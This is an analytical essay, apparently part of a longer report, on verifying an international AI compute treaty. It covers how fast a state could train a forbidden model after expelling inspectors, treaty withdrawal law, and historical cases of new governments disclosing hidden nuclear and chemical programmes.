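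B also doesn't have to start from zero. The treaty requires a declaration only for runs above 10^26 operations, so B could lawfully train a model up to 9 × 10^25 without telling anyone, then expel the inspectors and finish the remaining tenth in about three days. A could reduce this head start by requiring declarations at a lower threshold. If B had to declare every run above 10^25, its largest lawful undeclared run would still need about 26 more days to reach 10^26.

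### How much of that time A can use

A needs part of the breakout time to notice what is happening and part of it to act. The useful warning is whatever remains:

$$W = T_{\text{breakout}} - T_{\text{detection}} - T_{\text{response}}.$$

Detection time runs from the day B starts training to the day A has evidence of a breach. Response time is the time A takes to decide plus the time its action takes to stop the run. If $W$ is negative, A acts after B has the model.

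If a state stops cooperating openly, $W$ can be positive. Suppose B turns the inspectors away one morning and starts training that afternoon. A has no direct evidence of a run, but the treaty can make refusal itself a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends something similar, and notes that nuclear non-proliferation practice already allows inspectors' sponsors to presume a serious breach when a state won't cooperate. If A detects the refusal within a day and needs two weeks to agree on and carry out a response, then $W = 29 - 1 - 14 = 14$ days.

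The result is sensitive to the two-week response time, which is only a guess, and to the hardware. If B trains with 8-bit numbers, A has no time to spare in the same case. If B has a site like Google's in Omaha, A is about eight days late.

Secret cheating can leave others with much less warning. In the earlier case, B starts its run the day after a quarterly visit. If the inspectors discover it 90 days later, $W = 29 - 90 - 14 = -75$ days. Reliable daily monitoring would give 14 days of useful warning in the same case, so for a site this fast, the interval between checks matters more than the thoroughness of each visit.

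A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s gives A more time, because the run takes about 289 days. If an informant comes forward after 200 days, A has 75 days to spare, but if nobody does until day 300, the run is already over. Satellites are also more likely to miss the slower clusters.

Political upheaval can lengthen the response time even if A's sensors work perfectly. After a coup in B, A may spend the first week finding out who gives orders at the site. An election or crisis in A could also delay A's response. A's leaders would also have to work out why B stopped cooperating, since a frightened new government might expel foreigners for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

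### Why the margin shrinks

All these figures assume that a dangerous run takes 10^26 operations, but better algorithms will probably reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose the requirement halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25. B's site could train it in under four days, and the hidden cluster could train it in about 36 days. If the declaration threshold hadn't changed, B wouldn't have to declare the run.

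A and B could lower the threshold to keep up, but then inspectors would have to find smaller sites. With a threshold of 10^25, 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in 29 days. Such a site draws about 10 MW, roughly where Clymer's classifier stops working. With a threshold of 10^24, 1,000 chips and about 1 MW would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop. Checks on known chips remain more reliable because inspectors monitor each chip individually.

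States could also try to slow algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. If the research restrictions worked, breakout times would shrink more slowly.

The research restrictions would be hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that AI research is harder to detect than its historical analogues, because it needs relatively few chips, and only chips and data centres leave a notable physical footprint. MIRI, whose researchers wrote the proposed agreement, argues that supplier audits, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make a large secret project hard to hide. That is plausible for a project the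 size of B's, but much less so for one with 1,000 chips.

B could start a forbidden run on the chips it already has the same day it stopped cooperating. New construction is a smaller worry because it would give others more warning. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and satellites can follow much of the work.

The first count of existing chips is therefore especially important. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. An error in that search stays in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, enough to fill B's site ten times. Those chips may be spread among many owners who hold a few each, but A cannot be sure.

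### Stopping a run doesn't undo it

The weights of a finished model fit on a few drives. If A demands that B delete them, B can't prove that no other copy exists.

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. If A gets the site's power cut on day 20, B may already have saved about 69% of the work, and another site of the same size could finish the run in nine days. To prevent this, A would have to keep enough of B's other chips idle for as long as B had the saved weights. Fourteen days of useful warning might therefore let A delay the model but not prevent it.

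### Rebuilding the record after a gap

Suppose B readmits the inspectors after 60 days. They can re-establish fairly well what hardware B has. They take the last reliable chip list, add any shipments that foreign suppliers recorded during the gap, and check a new random sample of 300 chips, as before. They then replace the seals and cameras and inspect the network cables for changes.

To find out what the chips did, inspectors can start with how much computing the site could have done. In 60 days, B's H100s could perform about 2.1 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit format, enough for two undeclared runs. To rule out even one, inspectors must account for at least 52% of that capacity. After 180 days, the share rises to 84%. If the gap lasts less than 29 days, the site can't have completed a run from scratch in 16-bit format, though it could have extended an earlier run or used 8-bit numbers to finish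 a new one sooner.

The best evidence would be a log that continued after the inspectors left. A treaty could require recorders that store signed, encrypted entries in a sealed box at the site. When the inspectors returned, they would examine the seal, check that no entries were missing, compare the log with electricity records and rerun a sample of the work. But B would have had sole access to the box for 60 days. It may have tampered with the recorder or unplugged it, which would leave the log blank for the time the inspectors were away.

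A's own satellite images can help test B's explanation. If B claims it shut the site down, a series of thermal images showing a cold site would support the claim, and images showing a hot site would contradict it.

Without a usable log, examining the chips is unlikely to show whether B trained a forbidden model. Once the operator has cleared its memory, a chip that trained such a model may look no different from one that served customers. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can sometimes find traces of uranium long after the work has ended, though the IAEA faced a related problem in Iran when it lost its unbroken record of monitored items, known as continuity of knowledge. Interviews or a search of B's storage might turn up an undeclared model, but finding nothing would not prove that B had none.

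A can refuse to resume the agreement until B fills the gap, which may be impossible. Or it can accept a new starting count and plan as if B had a secret model trained with up to 2.1 × 10^26 operations, or twice that if B used 8-bit numbers.

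## What may a new government lawfully undo?

So far B has stopped cooperating without formally leaving the treaty. A new leadership in B may prefer to leave legally, because an open breach invites retaliation and a government that withdraws under the treaty's terms can claim to have kept its country's word. How much it can legally undo depends on treaty law and on the form of its predecessors' commitment.

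### The state is bound, whoever governs it

International law treats B as the same party under every government. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse not to. (The United States never joined the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.) So if B's new parliament repeals the law that makes the site's operator keep records, the repeal may be valid in B's courts and still put B in breach of the treaty.

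The rule also applies after coups and revolutions. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, and after he fell the restored government passed a law cancelling his contracts. Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, arbitrated the dispute in 1923 and held that Tinoco's government had been able to bind Costa Rica, even though Britain had never recognised it. The British companies still did badly, for reasons specific to their contracts. Iran's revolutionary government likewise inherited the nuclear treaty that the shah had ratified in 1970.

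### The lawful exits

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most states renounce nuclear weapons. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its country's "supreme interests". The party must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace this condition for withdrawal to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and state the reasons.

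The words "if it decides" in Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a withdrawing government judge its own emergency. It has to give its reasons, and the Security Council gets three months to react, but nothing in the clause lets anyone overrule the decision. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal under Article X.

New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, in which time B's site could finish about three undeclared runs. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required six months, enough for about six runs. But a treaty stays in force until the notice period ends, so B would breach it by turning A's inspectors away before then.

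A long notice period also gives a later government time to reverse a decision to withdraw. In November 2016 the Gambia gave the one year's notice required to leave the International Criminal Court. Its president lost an election weeks later, and his successor cancelled the notice in February 2017, which a three-month notice period would barely have allowed.

If a treaty has an end date, a new government that dislikes it only has to let it expire. The NPT originally had a 25-year term. Its members agreed in 1995, without a vote, to continue it indefinitely, according to the summary sheet *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011). New START was due to lapse on 5 February 2021 unless both sides extended it. The first Trump administration wanted to renegotiate it, but Joe Biden took office on 20 January and completed a five-year extension with Russia two days before the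 deadline.

A government that missed these exits might argue that circumstances have changed too much for the treaty to bind it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this plea, but *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, an Energy Charter legal note on an energy investment treaty, stresses that states can use it only in exceptional cases. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform.

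In 1977, Hungary's communist government agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Its democratic successor declared the treaty over in 1992, partly on the ground that political conditions had changed when communism fell. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997 because the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose, which was mainly to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation.

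A new government in B would presumably argue that AI had changed beyond recognition. That would be a weak argument, since anyone who drafts a compute treaty expects algorithms and chips to improve. Even an unexpected breakthrough might not be enough, because B would have to show that its own duties under the treaty had become radically different, not just that the treaty had become less useful.

B might do better to accuse A of breaching the treaty. FCDO (1980), the British government's printed text of the convention, lists a breach by the other side as a ground for ending or suspending a treaty. The breach must be serious, but B could easily claim that A's inspectors were stealing model weights, and disproving that would take a long time.

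### How firmly a government can promise

Governments can make much the same promise in several forms. The table gives the American versions in the usual order, from firmest to weakest.

| Form | How the United States makes it | How a successor ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate consents, then the president ratifies | The president gives notice and waits |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs | Both houses pass a repeal and the president signs |
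| Executive agreement | The president concludes it, usually under authority from Congress | The president gives whatever notice it requires |
| Executive order | The president signs it | The president signs another |
| Political statement | Leaders announce it | Leaders stop following it |

For an American president acting alone, the top two rows should be in the opposite order. He can't repeal a statute, but presidents have repeatedly left treaties without asking the Senate. When Jimmy Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether he needed the Senate's consent. In 2023 Congress passed a law to stop presidents from leaving NATO on their own, but it is unclear whether that law would hold up in court.

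Scholars also disagree about how easily a president can leave an executive agreement. Oona Hathaway argues that leaving one that Congress has approved will usually be harder than leaving a treaty. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, notes the objection that about 70% of international agreements contain withdrawal clauses, which a president can use whether the agreement is a treaty or an executive agreement.

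The commitments in the bottom rows are much less secure. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never went to the Senate as a treaty. Political statements are still very common. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) draws on databases of more than 3,000 nonbinding US agreements.

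A compute treaty would need domestic rules for companies as well as international commitments. If a country ratifies the treaty but requires its companies to keep records only by executive order, a successor can end the requirement almost immediately by revoking the order. A statute offers less protection in a parliamentary system than in the United States, because a new government usually controls the majority it needs to repeal it.

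### When the state itself breaks up

If B splits apart and the data centre ends up in a new country, C, which never signed anything, the law is less settled. Under a 1978 convention on state succession, treaties generally continue to bind the parts of a state that breaks up, though former colonies need not accept them. Few states have joined the convention, and China, Russia and the United States have not.

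C's neighbours could draw some support from the Danube case. The court held that the dam treaty passed to Slovakia when Czechoslovakia split in 1993. But the court relied on a rule about treaties that attach rights and duties to a particular territory, in this case a stretch of river. It's unclear whether that rule would cover a duty to admit inspectors to a data centre.

The Soviet collapse is a closer precedent. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. By the end of December the Soviet Union had dissolved and its long-range weapons were in four countries. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat at the United Nations and its status as a nuclear power, but about 1,900 long-range warheads were in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 81 in Belarus.

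Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992. The protocol made the four former Soviet republics parties to START I in place of the Soviet Union. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also agreed to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time", and their leaders promised in separate letters to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory.

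Ukraine's parliament then reopened the bargain. In November 1993 it approved START I with a list of conditions and declared that the promise to join the NPT quickly did not bind Ukraine. Two months later Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel and security assurances. Parliament dropped its objections, and Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994. START I took effect only then, because Russia had refused to bring it into force until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all joined the NPT. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

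This is fairly encouraging, since three new states accepted duties they had not negotiated, but the treaty took almost three years to enter into force. The delay was tolerable partly because Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily use the warheads on its soil. C's engineers, however, could probably run the data centre themselves, and in three years it could complete about 37 runs of 10^26 operations. C's leaders would also remember that the assurances given to Ukraine did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022, so they might ask for more in return.

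### How long American agreements last

The legal form of a promise matters only if it affects what governments do. Nyarko tested this with the official annual list of US treaties in force. The working-paper version of his study covers 7,966 treaties and executive agreements from 1982 to 2012, and Nyarko measures how long each one stayed on the list. He uses a model common in medical studies of survival:

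$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta T + \text{controls}}.$$

Here $h(t)$ is the risk that an agreement ends at age $t$, given that it has lasted that long, and $h_0(t)$ is a baseline risk. $T$ is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. The controls include the president, the subject and the president's support in Congress. Nyarko estimates $\beta$ separately for presidents with little support in Congress (−1.32) and those with more (−1.17). Since $e^{-1.32}$ is about 0.27 and $e^{-1.17}$ about 0.31, a treaty's risk of ending at any age is a bit under a third of an executive agreement's.

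For a typical agreement, which in this dataset is a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years, the chance of ending within the period is about 14% for a treaty and 40% for an executive agreement. (The paper also gives 15% and 50%, but these are cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time. Converting them with $1-e^{-H}$ gives 14% and 39%.)

Treaties last longer than executive agreements even when Nyarko leaves out the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, to allow for those that presidents made without Congress. But only about 1% of the defence agreements in his data are treaties, so it would be unusual for an American president to seek a compute agreement in this firmest form.

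Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that an agreement's age measures its strength. The official list doesn't show why an agreement disappeared. The United States may have walked out, the other side may have left, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one. The list also keeps agreements that a party is violating. This is a serious problem for applying the result to inspections, because the treaty stays on the list and counts as a survivor if B bars the inspectors without giving notice of withdrawal, or cheats in secret.

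Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko ignores how long the parties meant each agreement to last. The United States made four food-aid agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. Nyarko's method would count the end of each as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos's random sample of 234 international agreements has 76 that include the United States. Among those, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to cover subjects where future gains were hard to predict.

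She argues that a fixed term can make a promise more credible. In 1962, coffee exporters disagreed about quotas because African production was growing quickly and Latin American states wanted to lock in their share. They accepted a temporary division because they knew they would renegotiate it, which they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee market, so by this reasoning a renewable five-year compute treaty might hold better than a permanent one that B comes to resent. That seems right for the threshold, which the parties will have to revise anyway. A fixed term is riskier for inspections, because each renewal depends on whoever is in office at the time, and B could begin a forbidden run as soon as the treaty lapsed. The parties could give the threshold an end date but make the duty to admit inspectors indefinite.

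### Which governments hold back

American decisions on arms control also depend heavily on domestic politics. In nine of 24 decisions on whether to join, extend or leave arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, the United States refused to sign, failed to ratify or withdrew. Eight of the nine came after the Cold War. The exception was SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that President Carter stopped pursuing after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

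The United States stayed out of treaties or left them in two main situations, according to a comparison of the cases by the president's party, the strength of conservatives in the Senate, whether the treaty seemed one-sided and whether the Cold War had ended. In the first, a Democratic president faced a treaty that seemed one-sided, as with the 1996 ban on nuclear tests, which the Senate rejected in 1999. In the second, a Republican president had a strong conservative group in the Senate, as with the withdrawals from the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. Only Republican presidents left treaties already in force.

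These patterns fit 21 of the 24 decisions. The other three shared the same conditions but had opposite results. The United States joined START I and a 2002 arms treaty with Russia but left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The sample is small for four conditions and leaves out all the years in which a president simply stayed in a treaty, so it can't give A a probability of withdrawal. It suggests that fair terms help a treaty through the Senate but don't protect it from a later president. Winning Senate approval can also be expensive. Barack Obama won over 13 Republican senators for New START in 2010 after raising his planned spending on nuclear modernisation to $85 billion.

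*Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) reviews research on other countries, including work by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, that also links new leaders to broken alliance commitments. The link is particularly strong when the new leader relies on different supporters from the old one, and in countries that are not democracies. On this evidence, A should worry more about a new leader in B who brings a different group to power than about one from the same party.

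Mehrl expected arms purchases to follow the same pattern. Using orders from 1950 to 2022, he tested whether a change of leader made a country less likely to order from its recent suppliers the next year. He found no consistent effect, even in highly personalised dictatorships. In his most detailed model, a change in the ruling coalition reduced the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points, which he considers negligible. He suggests that suppliers keep selling to maintain their influence over the new leadership, though he doesn't test this.

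That result is weak evidence that a compute treaty would survive a new leader. An arms deal gives the buyer weapons and the seller money, so both have a reason to continue it. Under a compute treaty, B gives up something it could build now in return for a promise of similar restraint from A, which B may not trust. The result may be more relevant to chip sales. If B buys its chips from A's allies, they may keep supplying B's new government to preserve their influence, even after that government expels the inspectors.

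## When has a new government opened what the old one hid?

A new government in B could also show A's inspectors what its predecessors concealed. New governments have done this with nuclear or chemical programmes in South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, Romania and Syria. In each country, inspectors then had to work out whether the new account was complete, usually from old records and people who had helped keep the secret.

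### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had parts for a seventh. After F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, he closed the plant that enriched the bombs' uranium and ordered engineers to take the bombs apart. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, without mentioning that some of it had come from bombs. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993.

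South Africa's white minority government disclosed its own secret nuclear weapons program a year before the 1994 election that ended its rule. President de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and the war in Angola no longer seemed to threaten it. Some historians suspect he also didn't want the African National Congress to inherit the bombs.

The inspectors could weigh everything on South Africa's list, but to check whether anything was missing from it, they had to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant had ever made.

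An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of depleted waste called *tails*. All the uranium-235 that went in must be in one or the other. If $T$ is the mass of the tails, and $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_T$ are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, the mass of product is

$$P = T\,\frac{x_F - x_T}{x_P - x_F}.$$

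For illustration, if the plant left 300 tonnes of tails at 0.40% uranium-235, with natural feed at 0.711% and product at 90%, it made about 1,045 kg of product. If the tails were actually at 0.39%, it made about 1,079 kg. An error of 0.02 percentage points would hide about 67 kg, more than the roughly 55 kg in each South African bomb.

The inspectors' first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. They and the people who had run the plant went through its operating logs, including the records of a chemical accident that stopped production in 1979. In 1993 the inspectors concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainty in the data. After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added weapons specialists to the team, who audited the uranium's movements to and from the bomb-makers and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari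 with concrete.

De Klerk's government had shredded the bomb designs and many other technical papers before the speech. That kept the designs from spreading, but it left historians arguing about how much foreign help the programme had. The production logs survived, and the inspectors relied on them.

### Argentina and Brazil

Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil each developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection. Neither is known to have built a bomb. In November 1983, weeks before an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office, Argentina's generals announced their enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985, and its president, José Sarney, announced in 1987 that the country could enrich uranium too. He told Alfonsín beforehand, and the two presidents visited each other's plants.

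Brazil's first civilian government did not reveal everything. In 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that an air force base in the Amazon had a deep shaft that looked suited to a nuclear test, and the authorities denied that it was meant for one. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, went to the base and threw a shovelful of lime into the shaft to show he was closing it.

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA joined through a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994, and its inspectors check the same material.

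ABACC has survived Collor's impeachment, Dilma Rousseff's in 2016, and Argentina's collapse in 2001, when several presidents held office within two weeks. Its symmetry probably helps, because a president who expels the other side's inspectors should expect to lose access in return. But Brazil and Argentina had little reason to fight by 1991, and a similar agency might be much less stable between A and B.

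Inspectors also had to accept limits. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges from the IAEA behind panels to protect the design, and the two sides compromised on what inspectors could see. Argentina and Brazil declined for decades to accept the *Additional Protocol*, which gives the IAEA more information and access to look for undeclared work. ABACC therefore offers good evidence about known material but weaker evidence that the military-era record is complete.

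### Romania

A revolution overthrew Romania's communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in December 1989. In 1992 the new government told the IAEA that scientists at a research institute near Pitești had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without reporting it. The government asked the agency for a special inspection, which confirmed the breach.

The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, which is 80,000 times as much as the Romanians had separated. The IAEA's board told the UN Security Council about the breach for information only, and Romania faced no punishment. Ceaușescu had boasted in 1989 that his country could make nuclear weapons, but the small experiment doesn't show how far he meant to go. Romania had been under IAEA inspection all along, and the inspectors had missed the work for seven years.

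### Syria's chemical weapons

In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than a thousand people, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 locations. An international operation destroyed the chemicals, but inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in the declaration. By October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times and the inspectors had listed 26 unresolved issues, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group.

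Syrian rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later, the OPCW's director-general brought the new leaders a nine-point plan. The plan, described in UN Geneva's *Syria*, began with an inventory of sites, munitions, chemicals, documents and people. Inspectors then started visiting places that Assad had never declared. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) reports that more than 100 locations beyond the original 26 may have played a part in the programme.

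That month the inspectors found undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the 2013 attack. In June Damascus amended the declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. *Assad's chemical legacy*, an analysis from the Polish defence outlet Defence24, points out that all 42 were unfilled.

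Much of the press coverage mixes the inspectors' figures with the government's. The government's figures come from its UN envoy (in the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*), its foreign minister (in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*) and its OPCW ambassador (cited by Defence24).

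| Subject | What the inspectors report | What Damascus reports |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions found in May 2026 | "Dozens" | More than 70 |
| Inspections | More than 20 locations by late May | 32 visits by early June |
| Papers handed over | 37 boxes by March, three of which held over 7,500 pages | Over 60,000 pages by June, over 100,000 documents by October |
| Bombs destroyed in August 2026 | 42 | 42 |

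The two columns are consistent, because a team can visit one location twice and "dozens" can mean 70. But only the last row gives a number that both sides have confirmed.

The inspectors' search has depended on security as well as Damascus's goodwill. The host state must provide safe access, and OPCW (2025) warned that even the roads to the suspected sites were unsafe. Mines and unexploded bombs killed or injured more than 900 people in Syria between December 2024 and May 2025. The OPCW's staff left the country on 17 March 2026, after the American and Israeli war against Iran began, and returned once the region was calmer. Damascus also complains that Israeli air strikes have stopped work and endangered its teams. Defence24 notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much the strikes disrupted the search, but a strike can destroy documents and equipment that inspectors need.

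Evidence has also disappeared under the new government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and in the spring of 2026 the army was still investigating.

Syria's chemical weapons file was still open in late November. In May, 19 of the 26 old issues remained unresolved, and Defence24 gave the same count after the August destruction. *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report from the Syrian state news agency SANA, cites the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, as saying that in early November a team found more equipment probably linked to making or using chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that the declaration will ever be completely accurate.

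### Syria's uranium

Assad also hid a nuclear reactor, which North Korea helped build in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel bombed it in 2007, before it was finished. Assad's government then levelled the site and never properly answered the IAEA's questions. In 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

On 17 July 2026, Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about a site that the agency had never heard of. The Associated Press article *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that, according to Grossi, the agency's head, inspectors had to tear down walls to reach what was inside. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal and installed cameras. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) recounts that American officials had reportedly known the site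 held uranium but believed it was yellowcake, a much less processed form.

About 55 tonnes of the metal was in 8,808 fuel rods and the other 18 tonnes was scrap and waste, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's report *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*. The scrap is useful, as South Africa's tails were, because it helps inspectors estimate how much uranium the fuel plant handled in total. Syria also supplied accounting reports and design information for the hidden facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). Syria had still not brought an Additional Protocol into force.

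The IAEA's board withdrew its finding against Syria on 9 September, while crews were still excavating the reactor. In 2021 the OPCW's members had suspended some of Syria's rights until it resolved every open issue in its declaration. In November 2025 they let the OPCW's executive council restore those rights in light of "any progress made", and the council did so the following July, with most of the issues still open. Acting early was probably sensible, since a government that gets nothing until it has found every weapon may stop looking. But because both decisions came early, neither is proof that Syria has revealed everything.

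### Why the inspectors got anywhere

All of these governments had something to gain from openness. South Africa wanted to end its isolation, and the leaders of Argentina and Brazil wanted to calm their rivalry and get control of their armed forces. In Romania and Syria, the new leaders could blame what had been hidden on the men they had overthrown. The European Union fully restored its cooperation agreement with Syria in May 2026.

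These governments also gave up only part of what they had. South Africa dismantled its bombs but kept the enriched uranium, under inspection. Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment technology. Syria's uranium remains in Syrian custody, and its empty bombs were of little use for rebuilding the country.

A secret AI model would be more tempting to keep. B's new leaders could copy the weights, use them the same day and tell nobody. If these cases are a guide, the new leaders would be more willing to admit that the model exists and accept checks on it than to delete it. A would then have to decide whether to accept that.

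Records and physical traces mattered as much as motive. South Africa had its production logs and tails, and Syria had boxes of papers, buried barrels and tonnes of metal behind a wall. The Syrian foreign minister says Assad's officials hid or destroyed records. Where they did, inspectors have to search the ground instead.

Staff helped to explain the records. Most of South Africa's engineers were still in the country and employed after the transition, so inspectors could ask them why a figure looked wrong. In Syria the OPCW has interviewed former weapons experts, but the authorities also hold 18 suspects and are preparing to try them, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Victims have good reason to want trials, but trials also give chemists who might be charged good reason to say very little.

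### Governments that keep the secret

These cases can't show how often a new government opens its predecessor's files, because outsiders mostly hear about the governments that do. If a successor finds a hidden programme and continues it, the country looks to outsiders like one that never had a programme.

A few partial exceptions have come to light. While South Africa's leadership was giving the IAEA good access to its former nuclear weapons programme, it was hiding Project Coast, a chemical and biological weapons programme. De Klerk's speech about the bombs didn't mention Project Coast, and American and British diplomats pressed him about it in 1994. The public learned most of the details after police arrested the programme's head, Wouter Basson, in 1997 and found trunks full of its documents.

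In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty. Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to the sites involved, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

Sometimes the new government doesn't know what the old one hid. Albania's communist system fell in the early 1990s, but officials didn't come across about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in a bunker until around the end of 2002. Syria's new leaders reported the uranium 19 months after taking power. They say they had only just discovered it, and outsiders can't easily check that.

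This makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's old government made a secret training run. If half of all new governments would reveal such a run within two years, two years of silence should lower A's estimate to about 11%. If only a tenth would, the estimate should fall to about 18%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so A shouldn't be much reassured if B's new leaders report nothing.

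### What an AI project would have to keep

If B's new government wanted to open everything, it would find the job harder than South Africa did. A training run leaves no lasting waste like the tails from uranium enrichment, so inspectors would need documents for nearly everything.

Some would be in other people's files, which matters if the old government shredded its own.

| Record | What inspectors could test with it | Who else might have a copy |
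|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases, repairs and disposals | How many chips the site had on a given date | Manufacturers and shippers |
| Electricity readings | The most computing the site could have done | The power company |
| Job logs showing which chips ran what, and when | Whether the declared work fills that capacity | Probably nobody |
| Code, settings, training data and weights saved during a run | Whether part of the run gives the recorded result | Probably nobody |
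| Backup and file-transfer logs | Where copies of a model went | Cloud or network companies, in part |
| Staff lists and door records | Whom to interview about a particular month | Payroll or tax offices, in part |

The first two rows are the easiest to reconstruct, but they aren't precise enough alone. Suppose inspectors can determine from the chip and electricity records only that B's site achieved between 38% and 42% of its peak speed. At 100,000 chips, that range spans about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year, more than a whole undeclared run. South Africa's inspectors had a similar problem with small errors in the tails and needed the daily logs to resolve it.

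Job logs and saved weights are the records most likely to be missing. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving it every hour during B's 29-day run would fill about 1,400 terabytes, so an operator with no duty to keep old copies would probably delete most of them long before a revolution brought in a government that might ask for them.

B's new government would also have to show that nobody had rewritten the logs. As a fairly easy precaution, the site could calculate a *cryptographic hash* of each day's log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to A at the time. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents. Years later, a new government could hand over the log and A could check it against the hash. A match would rule out later editing, though the old government could still have written a false log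 to begin with.

South Africa could destroy its bomb designs and keep its production logs, since inspectors needed only the logs to estimate how much uranium it had made. An AI project can't separate the dangerous material from the evidence as easily. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the saved weights, which may be what the treaty was meant to prevent. If B's new leaders delete the weights to show good faith, they also destroy the best evidence of what the old government did.

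## How did inspections end in Iraq, North Korea and between the United States and Russia?

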